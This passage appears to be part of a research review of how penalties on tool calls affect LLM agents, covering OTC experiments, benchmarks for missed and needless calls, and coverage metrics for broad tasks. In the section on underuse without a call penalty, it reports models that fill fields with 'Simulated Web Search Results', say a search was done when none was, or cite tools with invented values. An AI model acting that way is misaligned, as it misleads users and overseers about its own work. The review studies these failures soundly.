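On about 7% of Natural Questions, the 7B PPO model, which made 68.3% fewer tool calls, was wrong where the baseline had been right. It made up for nearly all of these losses on other questions, so its average accuracy held steady, but that doesn't help a user who asks a question the model now gets wrong. Any two separately trained models will disagree on some questions, though, and without a comparison between two Search-R1 runs, we can't tell how many of these changes the penalty caused.

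The figures also don't match the accuracy results. The share of questions won minus the share lost should equal the change in accuracy. For the 7B GRPO model on Natural Questions, that difference is −3.4 points, but the model's accuracy was only 0.5 points below the same baseline's. This discrepancy of about 3 points is as large as many of the effects in question.

### Does OTC harm hard mathematics?

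*AdaTIR* criticises OTC for penalising tool calls regardless of a question's difficulty, which it argues often makes models worse at difficult questions. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument in *Learning When Not to Act*, but they did not test OTC. The experimental evidence for this argument comes mainly from Wang and colleagues' results on the AIME, which has 30 problems a year.

The 1.5B model solved 7 of the 30 problems in each of the 2024 and 2025 competitions with ToRL and 6 of each with OTC, so the reported fall from 23.3% to 20.0% is a difference of one problem in each competition. The 7B model solved 11 of the 2024 problems with both methods, and went from 8 of the 2025 problems with ToRL to 7 with OTC. In total, the models gave 33 correct answers with ToRL and 30 with OTC, while tool calls fell by half or more. OTC did not score higher than ToRL in any of the four comparisons,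 but the sampling error on a score of 7 out of 30 is about 8 percentage points, more than twice the size of the drop.

*AdaTIR* compares its own results with these, though the conditions differed. On the 2024 problems, it reports 33.3% with 0.5 calls per problem for AdaTIR and 20.0% with 1.1 calls for OTC. OTC's code was not public, so the OTC figures are the ones Wang and colleagues published, which they obtained with a limit of three calls. The AdaTIR model had a limit of one, although the accompanying text describes a limit of one for every method. The starting models also differed, since OTC began from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and AdaTIR from the instruction-tuned version.

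*AdaTIR* includes a ToRL run with AdaTIR's limit of one call, which scored 26.7%. Each method can therefore be compared with a baseline that has the same limit. On the 2024 problems, AdaTIR solved two more than its baseline and OTC solved one fewer. This is weak evidence that AdaTIR helps and weaker evidence that OTC does harm.

### OTC on newer models and longer tasks

Ye and colleagues found far stronger evidence of harm when they re-implemented OTC on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models had four tools (web search, page retrieval, a Python interpreter and a file reader) and could make up to 20 calls per question. The table compares the OTC-trained models with the same models before training, on GAIA's long tasks and on 500 questions from 2Wiki.

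| Model | GAIA, success (%) | Calls | 2Wiki, success (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5 → 28.1 | 8.27 → 4.14 | 66.0 → 52.0 | 3.09 → 1.51 |
| 9B | 40.2 → 40.6 | 8.26 → 5.01 | 75.8 → 70.6 | 5.64 → 2.24 |
| 27B | 51.3 → 52.1 | 10.66 → 5.57 | about 80 → 66.8 | 6.78 → 2.11 |

On GAIA, OTC removed 39% to 50% of the tool calls without lowering the success rate. On 2Wiki, all three models became less accurate, two of them by about 14 percentage points. The 4B model's accuracy also fell from 45.2% to 30.6% on HotpotQA and from 47.2% to 33.6% on Bamboogle.

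Performance fell less on the longer tasks because they had more unnecessary calls to remove. Before training, the 9B model used all 20 calls on 15.6% of its GAIA attempts, and almost all of those attempts ended in a wrong answer, so stopping them early loses almost no correct answers. Most of the linked-fact questions need two steps, so a model that goes from three calls to one or two soon starts to drop calls it needs.

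These comparisons use an untrained baseline, so they mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of training in general. Training alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the same 4B model trained with Ye and colleagues' own reward scored 44.8% on HotpotQA with 1.25 calls per question, while the OTC version scored 14 points lower with 0.77 calls. However, Ye and colleagues were testing OTC as a rival to their own method, and their re-implementation may perform worse than the original.

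### Why tool productivity can rise as answers get worse

Wang and colleagues' preferred measure would count several of these declines as progress. Tool productivity is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| | Correct answers | Tool calls | Tool productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| After the penalty | 45 | 90 | 0.50 |

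Productivity has risen by two-thirds, but 15 more people have received a wrong answer. This ratio of correct answers to tool calls rises whenever calls fall by a larger proportion than correct answers do. It is infinite for a model that never calls a tool and gets even one question right.

In some experiments, productivity rose even though accuracy fell. The 3B PPO model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, while its productivity rose by 51.3%. Ye and colleagues' 4B model lost 14 points on 2Wiki, but its productivity, calculated from their figures, rose by about 61%. Their own summary measure, which multiplies the success rate by the share of the 20-call limit left unused, has a milder form of the same flaw. For the 9B model on 2Wiki, it rose from 0.544 to 0.627 even though the success rate fell by 5.2 points.

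*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* instead reports how much accuracy a model loses for each call it saves. This ratio separates the good results from the bad. On Natural Questions, the 7B PPO model trained with OTC lost about 0.1 points per call saved, while the 3B PPO model lost 6.6. Ye and colleagues' 4B model lost nearly 9 points per call saved on 2Wiki.

### A penalty that raised accuracy

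*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whether the tables, charts and figures in a scientific paper support or refute a claim. The models could call tools that pick out a row or column of a table, convert a chart to text, or zoom in on part of an image. The reward included OTC's efficiency term. To isolate its effect, Zhou and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3.5 model with and without that term, keeping the rest of the reward the same.

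With the term, accuracy rose from 76.96% to 81.20% on one benchmark and from 73.47% to 78.61% on the other, while calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim. The prompt at test time encouraged tool use, so instructions alone don't explain the drop in calls. This comparison is better controlled than Ye and colleagues' because both versions went through the same kind of training, and its result was the opposite.

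The task probably explains much of the difference. The model could already see the images, so a tool call gave it a clearer view of them, whereas a database query would return information it didn't have. The tools could also misread small labels or crowded tables, which made unnecessary calls risky as well as wasteful. Responses also shrank from about 2,760 tokens to 1,360, and the shorter reasoning may itself have helped.

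It may also matter that Zhou and colleagues switch off the efficiency term when no rollout in a group is correct. This removes the pressure to fail with as few calls as possible, which OTC has when it includes a format reward.

Models that make fewer tool calls can also make better ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that models which reasoned at length before each call made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded, and outperformed models that called often after little thought. That difference did not come from a penalty on tool calls, and the pattern does not fit Zhou and colleagues' model well, because that model's responses got shorter.

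### Stronger penalties and collapse to no calls

If penalties on tool calls cause underuse, stronger penalties should cause more of it. The most systematic test of this is Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project from a Stanford course. Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, to choose between a calculator, a lookup tool and answering immediately. The network succeeded on about 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones without the right tools, and almost always succeeded with them. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and each tool call reduced its reward by a fixed amount.

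| Penalty per call | Accuracy (%) | Calls, easy tasks | Calls, medium tasks | Calls, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.05 | 98.2 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 97.5 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.20 | 97.3 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.30 | 92.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 72.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty rose, the network first stopped using tools where they helped least, which is what a developer would want. At a penalty of 0.20, it made over a third fewer calls and lost only 2.5 points of accuracy. At higher penalties it began to skip calls it needed, and at 1.00 it made no calls.

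The drop to an average of 0.71 calls on medium tasks at a penalty of 0.30 is about what would result if the model made no calls on the roughly one third of tasks that needed both tools, and one call on each of the rest. Two calls incur a penalty of 0.60, more than the 0.50 they add to the chance of success, whereas a single call incurs only 0.30. Srinivasan does not break the calls down by type of task, so this is an inference from the averages. If it is right, a penalty per call stops tool use first on the tasks that need several tools, because the total penalty grows with each call while the reward for the answer stays the same.

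Srinivasan's toy network, with its hand-set probabilities, can illustrate this logic but can't establish how a language model behaves. It was also trained with PPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group of rollouts as GRPO does. The smooth decline may therefore not occur in language models. In Xu and colleagues' runs with a language model, even the weakest penalties cut searching by more than half. A uniform penalty can still do little harm on some tasks, as Zeng and colleagues found in mathematics.

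Wang and colleagues varied a multiplier on OTC's reward. The multiplier scales the whole reward, so the penalty for a call relative to the reward for a correct answer stays the same, and the experiment does not test penalty strength. Doubling the multiplier lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 35.4% and raised searches from 1.04 to 1.57. The multiplier does not change how rollouts are ranked, yet this 9-point change in accuracy is larger than the difference between OTC and Search-R1 in all but one of their 28 comparisons. Small differences between single training runs therefore deserve little weight.

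Ye and colleagues trained a 27B language model with OTC, and after 300 steps it had almost entirely stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per rollout. They had to take its test results from an earlier checkpoint. In a longer, 1,000-step run, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success on the training tasks fell too. It did not resume calling tools even though it was failing more often, as one would expect if training no longer sampled enough calls for the model to learn their value. When they trained with their own reward at the same learning rate, tool use levelled off at about three calls per rollout.

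The 4B and 9B models did not collapse under OTC. Size may not be the reason, because the 27B runs used a higher learning rate.

### Limits of short-answer tests

Wang and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters and one tool each. Ye and colleagues went up to 27 billion parameters and four tools, but all these experiments grade one short answer as right or wrong, and many use questions that two searches can answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) grouped about 67,600 answers for each of three reward designs by how many searches the model made. On all four linked-fact benchmarks, accuracy peaked at two searches. Models probably search more on harder questions, so the peak does not prove that a third search is useless.

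*Search-E1* (2026) tested the effect of extra searches more directly by raising the limit from four to eight for three models that had already finished training. Accuracy on linked-fact questions rose by less than 0.2 points. The models had trained with a limit of four and seldom exceeded it, but the result still suggests that longer searches improve scores on these benchmarks very little. The benchmarks can detect when a model drops from two searches to one, as on 2Wiki, but a model that consults only one of five drug databases could still pass them easily.

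None of the experiments compares coverage with and without a penalty. Zhou and colleagues came closest, by checking whether the evidence needed to judge a claim appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning or tool results. The evidence appeared for 90% of claims after training, against 83% for the untrained model without tools, but they did not check the version trained without OTC's term. Ye and colleagues listed two or three necessary facts for each training task and used the list in their reward, but they reported only success rates and costs in their test results.

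## Tests that count the tool calls models should have made

Training experiments compare accuracy and call counts, but neither shows which calls a model should have made and didn't. Researchers can test whether a logged call was needless by removing it and checking whether the answer still holds. Missed calls don't appear in the log, so to count them, researchers need separate evidence that a call was necessary.

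### Evidence that a call was needed

The simplest approach is to ask for something the model cannot know. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed was after the tested models' training data ended. A model that answers without searching must be guessing. However, the wording of a question can reveal that a search is needed, for example by mentioning a market report from a named day. The paper therefore treats its scores as measures of what triggers a search and makes no strong claim about whether models know the limits of their knowledge.

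*MANTRA* (2026) tests agents on manuals that require certain lookups before certain actions, so a program can check the log for each required call. Across six domains and six models, missing calls accounted for 76% of failed checks. Models tended to change records without first doing the lookups that the manual required. Skipping a required lookup breaks the manual's rules even if the lookup would have changed nothing.

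Most questions come with no manual, so researchers also run the same question with the tool switched off and then with its use forced. If the model fails without the tool and succeeds with it, the call was needed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) let models choose whether to search, then repeated the searched prompts with search disabled. Searching generally improved those responses. Responses to prompts on which the models had not searched scored higher still, and the paper concludes that models are good at judging when search is not needed. But the comparison has no run that forces a search on those prompts, so it can reveal needless searches but not missed ones. The prompts may have been easier, and searching might have improved some of the answers further.

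### Skipped calls on tasks with invented values

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, made the necessary information impossible to guess by inventing it. The test has 1,000 tasks, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool, and 250 control tasks offer the same tools but need none. When a task requires a tool, the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. If a model would recall a share price of $180, for example, the tool might return $212. A simple program and two language models label each attempt, and the majority label counts. There are four failure labels:

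- **Tool-Skip:** the model makes no valid call on a task that requires one.
- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool but does not use the result.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model calls the tool but adds invented details to the result.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** the model calls a tool on a control task.

The table shows six of the 19 models on the main leaderboard. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that require a tool, and the last is a percentage of the control tasks.

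| Model | Correct tool use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 had the best score, 86.33%. On the tasks that required a tool, skipping the call was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models, with rates between 11.8% and 28.5%. Seventeen models almost never made a needless call on the control tasks, so underuse was a much bigger problem for them than overuse. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it included instructions on when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

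Some of these skips may be failed attempts. A badly formatted call counts as a skip, which might explain why Llama-3.1-8B called tools on nearly every control task yet "skipped" a fifth of the calls it needed. Because the test uses invented values, every skip also counts as a failure, even if the model answers from memory with a figure that is correct in the real world. The skip rate therefore shows how often a model fails to consult a source when it should, but not how often a user would receive a false answer.

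### Wrong statements in steps without a search

A task with several steps can contain both needless and missed searches. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged each step in the traces of two search models built on Qwen2.5-7B, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. For each step with a search, they asked the model to answer the same sub-question from memory and the preceding text, and counted the search as unnecessary if the answer was correct. For each step without a search, they checked whether what the model had written was true, and counted a false statement as a missed search.

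On four sets of questions that require linking several facts, R1-Searcher did not need 20.2% of its searches, and Search-R1 did not need 27.7%. Of the steps without a search, 63% were wrong for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. Both models therefore sometimes searched when they did not need to and sometimes relied on memory when it was wrong. The average number of searches per question would not show either error.

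The figures for missed searches are probably too high, because a step can be wrong for reasons that another search might not fix, such as the model misreading an earlier document or combining two correct facts badly. The percentages for needless and missed searches also have different denominators (steps with a search and steps without one), so they don't show which error was more frequent overall.

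Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce both errors by changing the reward. They noticed that rollouts tended to be more accurate when the model assigned high probabilities to the words of its search queries. Their method, β-GRPO, measures confidence by the lowest probability of any token in a rollout's search queries. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if that probability is above a threshold of 0.4, and 0 otherwise. A correct rollout without any searches also earns 1.

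Two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model were trained, one with the β-GRPO reward and one with an ordinary outcome reward. The β-GRPO model had lower rates of missed searches (34.7% against 42.0%) and needless searches (19.9% against 21.1%), and higher average accuracy across seven benchmarks (34.4% against 30.9%). In one example, the ordinary model reasoned that a football club was probably Brazilian but gave no definite answer, while the β-GRPO model searched and answered "Brazil".

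Better reasoning could explain part of the drop in missed searches, because any reduction in false statements lowers the measured rate. The method also worked only on a model that could already search. When the researchers started from an untrained model, the confidence requirement prevented it from learning to search effectively, perhaps because its confidence in its early queries was too low to earn a reward. A later method, HiPRAG, includes this kind of step-level check in the training reward.

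### Too many calls, too few, or calls on the wrong questions

A model can make the right number of calls and still make them on the wrong questions. *To Call or Not to Call* separates the decision into three parts:

- **Need:** whether the model's score without the tool falls below an acceptable level.
- **Utility:** the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- **Affordability:** whether the utility justifies the cost of the call.

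If a model scores 0.3 on a question without a search and 0.9 with one, it needs the search, and the search's utility is the gain in score, 0.6. If it scores 0.2 both times, it needs help, but the search doesn't improve its score. A model that scores 1 without a call can't gain anything from one. If the model is limited to K calls, the best policy is to use them on the K questions with the largest positive utility.

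To measure these quantities, the researchers ran seven models on each question without the tool, with the tool forced, and with the choice left to the model. The table shows the results on 500 requests to describe people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. Scores measure factual accuracy from 0 to 1, and percentages are the share of requests on which the model searched. The best choice uses the better of the no-tool and forced-tool results for each request.

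| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen-3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
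| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-OSS-120B searched half as often as it should have. Mistral3.1-24B never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. The last three models searched far too often. Qwen3-30B-A3B searched at nearly the ideal rate but scored 0.08 below the best choice, so many of its searches must have been on the wrong requests.

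The best-choice scores exaggerate these gaps because they take the better of two noisy results after both are known. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same with and without search, yet its best-choice score is 0.08 higher than either. Its answers vary from run to run, so picking the better one would raise the score even if search made no difference.

Whether a model needs search is a good but imperfect guide to whether search will help. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B scored below the acceptable level on 350 of the 500 requests, and search improved 44% of those responses. Search worsened 32% of its responses to the 150 requests it handled well alone.

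The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict need from each open model's hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Letting the classifier decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's search rate from 30% to 72% and its score from 0.72 to 0.76. Mistral3.1-24B's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79, so at least some of the searches these two models had skipped were worth making. With a calculator, the same approach raised Mistral's call rate from 5% to 43% on maths problems with large numbers, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. A model that cannot use a tool well may be right to avoid it, even on questions it gets wrong without it. Classifiers trained to predict utility directly brought only small gains, because utility also depends on what the tool will return.

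### Prompts that discourage calls

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces a test that controls how much a model needs a tool. Its 18 environments cover calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy knowledge question might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented place that the model can look up only with the tool. By default, the six open models tested overused tools; Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

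Telling models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced tool calls, including useful ones. The table shows the average change across the six models compared with a neutral prompt. It also includes Probe and Prefill, a method that decides separately for each task whether to call a tool.

| Difficulty | Calls saved per task, "sparingly" | Accuracy lost (points) | Calls saved per task, Probe and Prefill | Accuracy lost (points) |
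|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | 6.3 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 0.47 | 7.9 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Hard | 0.35 | 11.1 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

The models responded to the instruction by cutting more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, so they took some account of difficulty. But each call cut on a hard task lowered accuracy nearly three times as much as one cut on an easy task. The instruction's effect resembled that of a uniform penalty, without any retraining. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, losing almost no accuracy on hard tasks.

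### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

Probe and Prefill uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's hidden states. The researchers ran each model without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained the probe on 900 tasks to predict that label from the hidden states just before the model began its response. On new tasks, the probe had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a task that needs a tool higher than one that does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

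The method uses this prediction to write the start of the model's response. If the probe's score is below a chosen threshold, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the response and can still depart from the suggestion. With a threshold of 0.5, Probe and Prefill cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The "sparingly" instruction cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. On a separate set of search tasks, the method reduced searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy. The Llama models often did not follow the opening sentence, so the researchers had to force the response format to control them.

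These results suggest that a model can miss a call even when its hidden states contain usable information about whether it needs one. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap under their stricter standard of ten correct answers without the tool. When they used a probe to force or block calls, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrong decisions about calling the tool fell from 37.8% to 14.8% on arithmetic problems and from 28.7% to 15.9% on factual questions.

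Probes seem to work best when difficulty is visible in the question itself. A long multiplication looks hard, but an obscure factual question can look much like an easy one. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the need for a search was harder to detect from hidden states than the need for a calculator. The high scores in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* may be partly due to tasks with very large numbers and invented names, but such cues don't fully explain them, because the probe still scored at least 0.83 within each difficulty level.

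### Underuse without a penalty on calls

Several causes besides call penalties lead models to miss calls, so a high rate of missed calls is not good evidence that a developer used a penalty.

One cause of missing tool calls lies outside the model. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) investigated a business system whose model had stopped calling tools. The system required responses in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The researchers gave six open models tasks such as checking whether a company was legitimate. Every model called tools in all five runs when the JSON format was not enforced, but none made any calls when it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, tested for comparison, still called tools every time with the format enforced.

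Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang, a program for running language models. To guarantee valid JSON, SGLang blocks every token that would break the format. The response must start with a curly bracket, but Qwen models start a tool call with an angle bracket, so the call cannot begin. SGLang blocks tokens after the model has scored them, which explains why extra training and even a setting that requires a tool call made no difference. Li and colleagues traced only this program in detail and focused on Qwen's call format, so the mechanism is less certain for the other models.

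The responses could still look complete. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and some outputs included a statement that a search was needed, although none took place. Adding a second model run solved the problem. The model first called tools freely, then wrote the JSON response with tools switched off, and the share of sessions with tool calls rose from 0% to 100%.

Models can also announce a call and never make it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes having models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, to reduce needless calls. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models described the calls they intended to make but did not produce valid requests. Soni left two small models off the main leaderboard because neither had made a properly executed call on the tasks that required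 one. Some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. The software that reads the models' output may have failed to recognise calls from one of them. Tests for underuse therefore have to check the raw output as well as the list of executed calls.

Fine-tuning on examples of when not to call tools can have a similar effect. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether models could choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, admitting that they could not answer, and answering directly. Every question required a tool or outside information, so a direct answer was always wrong. Many models called tools that did not exist or invented missing details. To correct this, the researchers added examples of asking and declining to the training data of a 4-billion-parameter model. When it had no tools, the model then invented a call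 4.3% of the time, down from 16%. But its score on a standard test of making correct calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Ross and colleagues attribute this drop to the model becoming too cautious.

Training on pairs of good and bad responses, some of which showed a correct call beside a faulty one, worked better. The score on the standard test then fell only to 54.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed no loss. Neither method penalized the model for making calls, so the balance of examples alone was enough to change how readily it used tools.

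Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes can also reduce tool use. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three versions of a model, one first trained on examples with few tool calls, one on examples with a moderate number, and one on examples with many. All three then received the same reinforcement learning, with no penalty on calls. The version trained on the fewest calls eventually used tools in about 75% of its rollouts, while the other two increasingly avoided them. All three reached about the same training accuracy, so the calls that the other two dropped may have been of little use.

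A model's earlier training can also raise its tool use. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for accuracy made about one call per question. A model first trained on tool use and then trained with the same accuracy reward made three to five.

### What tests of finished models can show about training

Tests of finished models can show that a model skips calls in a particular set-up and how much accuracy it loses as a result, but they are less reliable as descriptions of the model in general. Llama-3.1-8B called tools on 98% of Soni's control tasks, where it needed none. Yet when Cheng and colleagues gave it a calculator, it failed to use it on 74% of the arithmetic problems where it needed help. The two tests used different tools, prompts, call formats and criteria for when a tool was needed.

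These tests also can't identify which reward produced a behaviour. Search-R1's training included no penalty on calls, and a third of its statements in steps without a search were still wrong. If a model trained with a penalty had the same error rate, the penalty might have contributed nothing. To measure the penalty's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, one with the penalty and one without, and test both for missed calls under the same conditions. Most of the tests described here count missed calls without this paired training, which the OTC experiments included, though they did not count missed calls directly. Wu and colleagues did both, but their reward concerned confidence in search queries, not the number of calls.

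A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information about the need for a tool even when the model fails to call one. This doesn't identify the cause of the missed call either, because a call penalty, unbalanced training examples or a blocked output format could each produce the same pattern.

Most of these tests also check for only a single necessary call, so they would pass a model that queried just one of the five drug databases, as the short-answer benchmarks would. To detect the four missing queries, a test needs a list of everything a complete answer should draw on.

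## Tasks that need many data sources

A list of everything a complete answer should draw on is most useful for broad questions, meaning those that need many separate sources. Broad questions are not always difficult, in the sense that a correct answer is hard to reach. The questions in BrowseComp are difficult but narrow. A model may search at length for one obscure name, but it can stop once it has found and checked it. The doctor's drug question is easy but broad, because one query is enough to find the correct answer, "yes, at half the usual dose", but a complete answer requires five databases.

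A lot of professional work needs many data sources, and a result can look sound even when one is missing. A literature review that cites four successful trials reads well even if it omits two that failed. A protein can look like a promising drug target in genetic studies even though an abandoned trial has already shown that blocking it harms the liver. A patient with a plausible first diagnosis can have a second illness that only another test would reveal. A company's accounts may look sound while a court register lists a lawsuit against it, and a security alert may look harmless until someone checks a second log and finds the same account signing in from another country.

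A developer who measures difficulty by how often the model fails would class all of these tasks as easy. Broad tasks also give the model no clear signal to stop. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepSearchQA* that a model compiling a complete list has to distinguish items it has not found yet from items that do not exist, which is seldom necessary for a question with one answer.

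### Three ways to measure coverage

Researchers can measure coverage by source, by required call or by fact, and the same answer can score quite differently on each. Suppose a complete answer to the drug question takes eight queries. The product labels, the side-effect reports and the trial results need two each, and the interactions database and the regulators' notices need one each. A model makes both label queries and the interactions query. It then searches the side-effect database for kidney disease but not for age, so it misses the bleeds in patients over 70. Its final answer also leaves out the interaction it found with the blood thinner.

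The table uses the invented shares from the earlier example, in which the labels supply 40% of the relevant facts, the interactions database 25% and the side-effect reports 15%. The one side-effect query returned a third of the relevant facts in those reports, or 5% of the total.

| Measure | What the model did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Queried 3 of 5 databases | 60% |
| Required calls | Made 4 of 8 queries | 50% |
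| Facts obtained | 40% + 25% + 5% | 70% |
| Facts stated in the answer | 40% + 5% | 45% |
| Complete or not | Incomplete | 0 |

Coverage by source is easiest to check from a log, but it gives full credit for a database that the model queried badly. Coverage by call is stricter, but it can penalise a model that gets the same facts with one well-designed query instead of two. Coverage by fact is closest to what the doctor needs, but it requires an answer key.

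The two fact scores also distinguish failing to look for facts from failing to extract them. The model never obtained 30% of the facts, and it obtained another 25% but left them out. More tool calls could help only with the facts it never obtained.

### Benchmarks that ask for complete lists

DeepSearchQA has 900 prompts in 17 fields, and the most interesting are those whose answer is a set of items. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model listed). If the full list has ten items and a model gives six, all correct, its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 75%. If it gives all ten along with ten wrong ones, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 50% and its F1 score is 67%. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the leading agents of January 2026 stopped too early,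 while others padded their lists with doubtful items to raise recall.

A long list can come from a single source. One prompt asks for every country that meets three conditions on population, life expectancy and measles immunisation, all from World Bank data. Another prompt asks where to move house, which requires a price index, a map of green space, employment statistics and a check for clean air zones. Each source removes cities from the list. A model that skips the clean air zone check returns a city that should have been removed, so its precision falls while its recall stays the same. In the drug example, skipping a source loses facts instead, so recall falls. Low recall alone is therefore not a reliable sign of missed sources.

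WideSearch is a benchmark of 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that each require a whole table of facts that a grader can check. *Web2BigTable* (2026) describes the benchmark's three scores: the share of tables that are entirely correct, an F1 score for whole rows and an F1 score for single cells. *SearchOS-V1* (July 2026) compares six systems on single cells. Precision ranged from 78.3% to 83.9% and recall from 70.2% to 79.7%, and every system had lower recall than precision.

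ReAct, the simplest of these systems, uses a standard loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 70.2%. SearchOS, the best system, uses several agents that work together, and it scored 83.9% and 79.7%. These averages imply that for every 100 cells in the reference table, ReAct filled in about 85 and got 70 right, while SearchOS filled in about 95 and got 80 right. SearchOS thus gained mainly by filling in more cells at about the same accuracy. The cell counts are rough because the published scores are averages over questions whose tables differ in size.

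### Failing to look and failing to extract

An empty cell could mean that the model never searched for the value, or that it read the right page and missed it. Some benchmarks narrow down the cause by scoring the rows and their contents separately. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean counterpart of WideSearch, first checks whether the model found the right members of the set, then checks the details only for the members it found. *Table-as-Search* (2026) similarly separates finding entities from extracting information about them. One paper uses the name "Column-F1" for the score on finding entities and the other uses it for the score on their details, so the two Column-F1 scores are not comparable.

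A missing row can still have either cause, and only the trace of the model's calls and results can show which. If the missing item appears in a tool result, the model failed to extract it; otherwise, the model either didn't look or looked in the wrong place. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) classify traces along these lines in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. They use a language model as the judge, with categories that people first drew up from sample traces. To distinguish the causes, they gave their search agents only two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages.

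Their category of premature stopping covers agents that answer before collecting all the evidence, which they say happens often on tasks that require exhaustive searching or counting. In "surface-level skimming", agents read the snippets in search results but never open the pages. Both are forms of underuse. In "observation neglect", by contrast, the agent retrieves the evidence but ignores it. Agents can also make many calls and still search poorly, by repeating a vague query or following irrelevant links. A reward for making more calls might reduce premature stopping, but it could easily encourage these unproductive searches.

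### Judging calls by the evidence they obtain

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced TAE-Bench, which checks what each tool call contributed. It has 191 tasks, such as auditing expense claims against receipts and a company policy. Three experts solved each task independently, and the researchers merged the experts' work into an "evidence graph" of the facts, intermediate results and final states that a solution might use. The graphs contain 11,846 items, or about 62 per task.

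A program compares every call with the graph. A call is effective if it obtains an item the model doesn't yet have or enables a later call to obtain one. All other calls are redundant, repeated or failed. The effective interaction rate is the share of effective calls in a successful run. On one task that both models solved, two of three calls by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were effective, compared with two of fifteen by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

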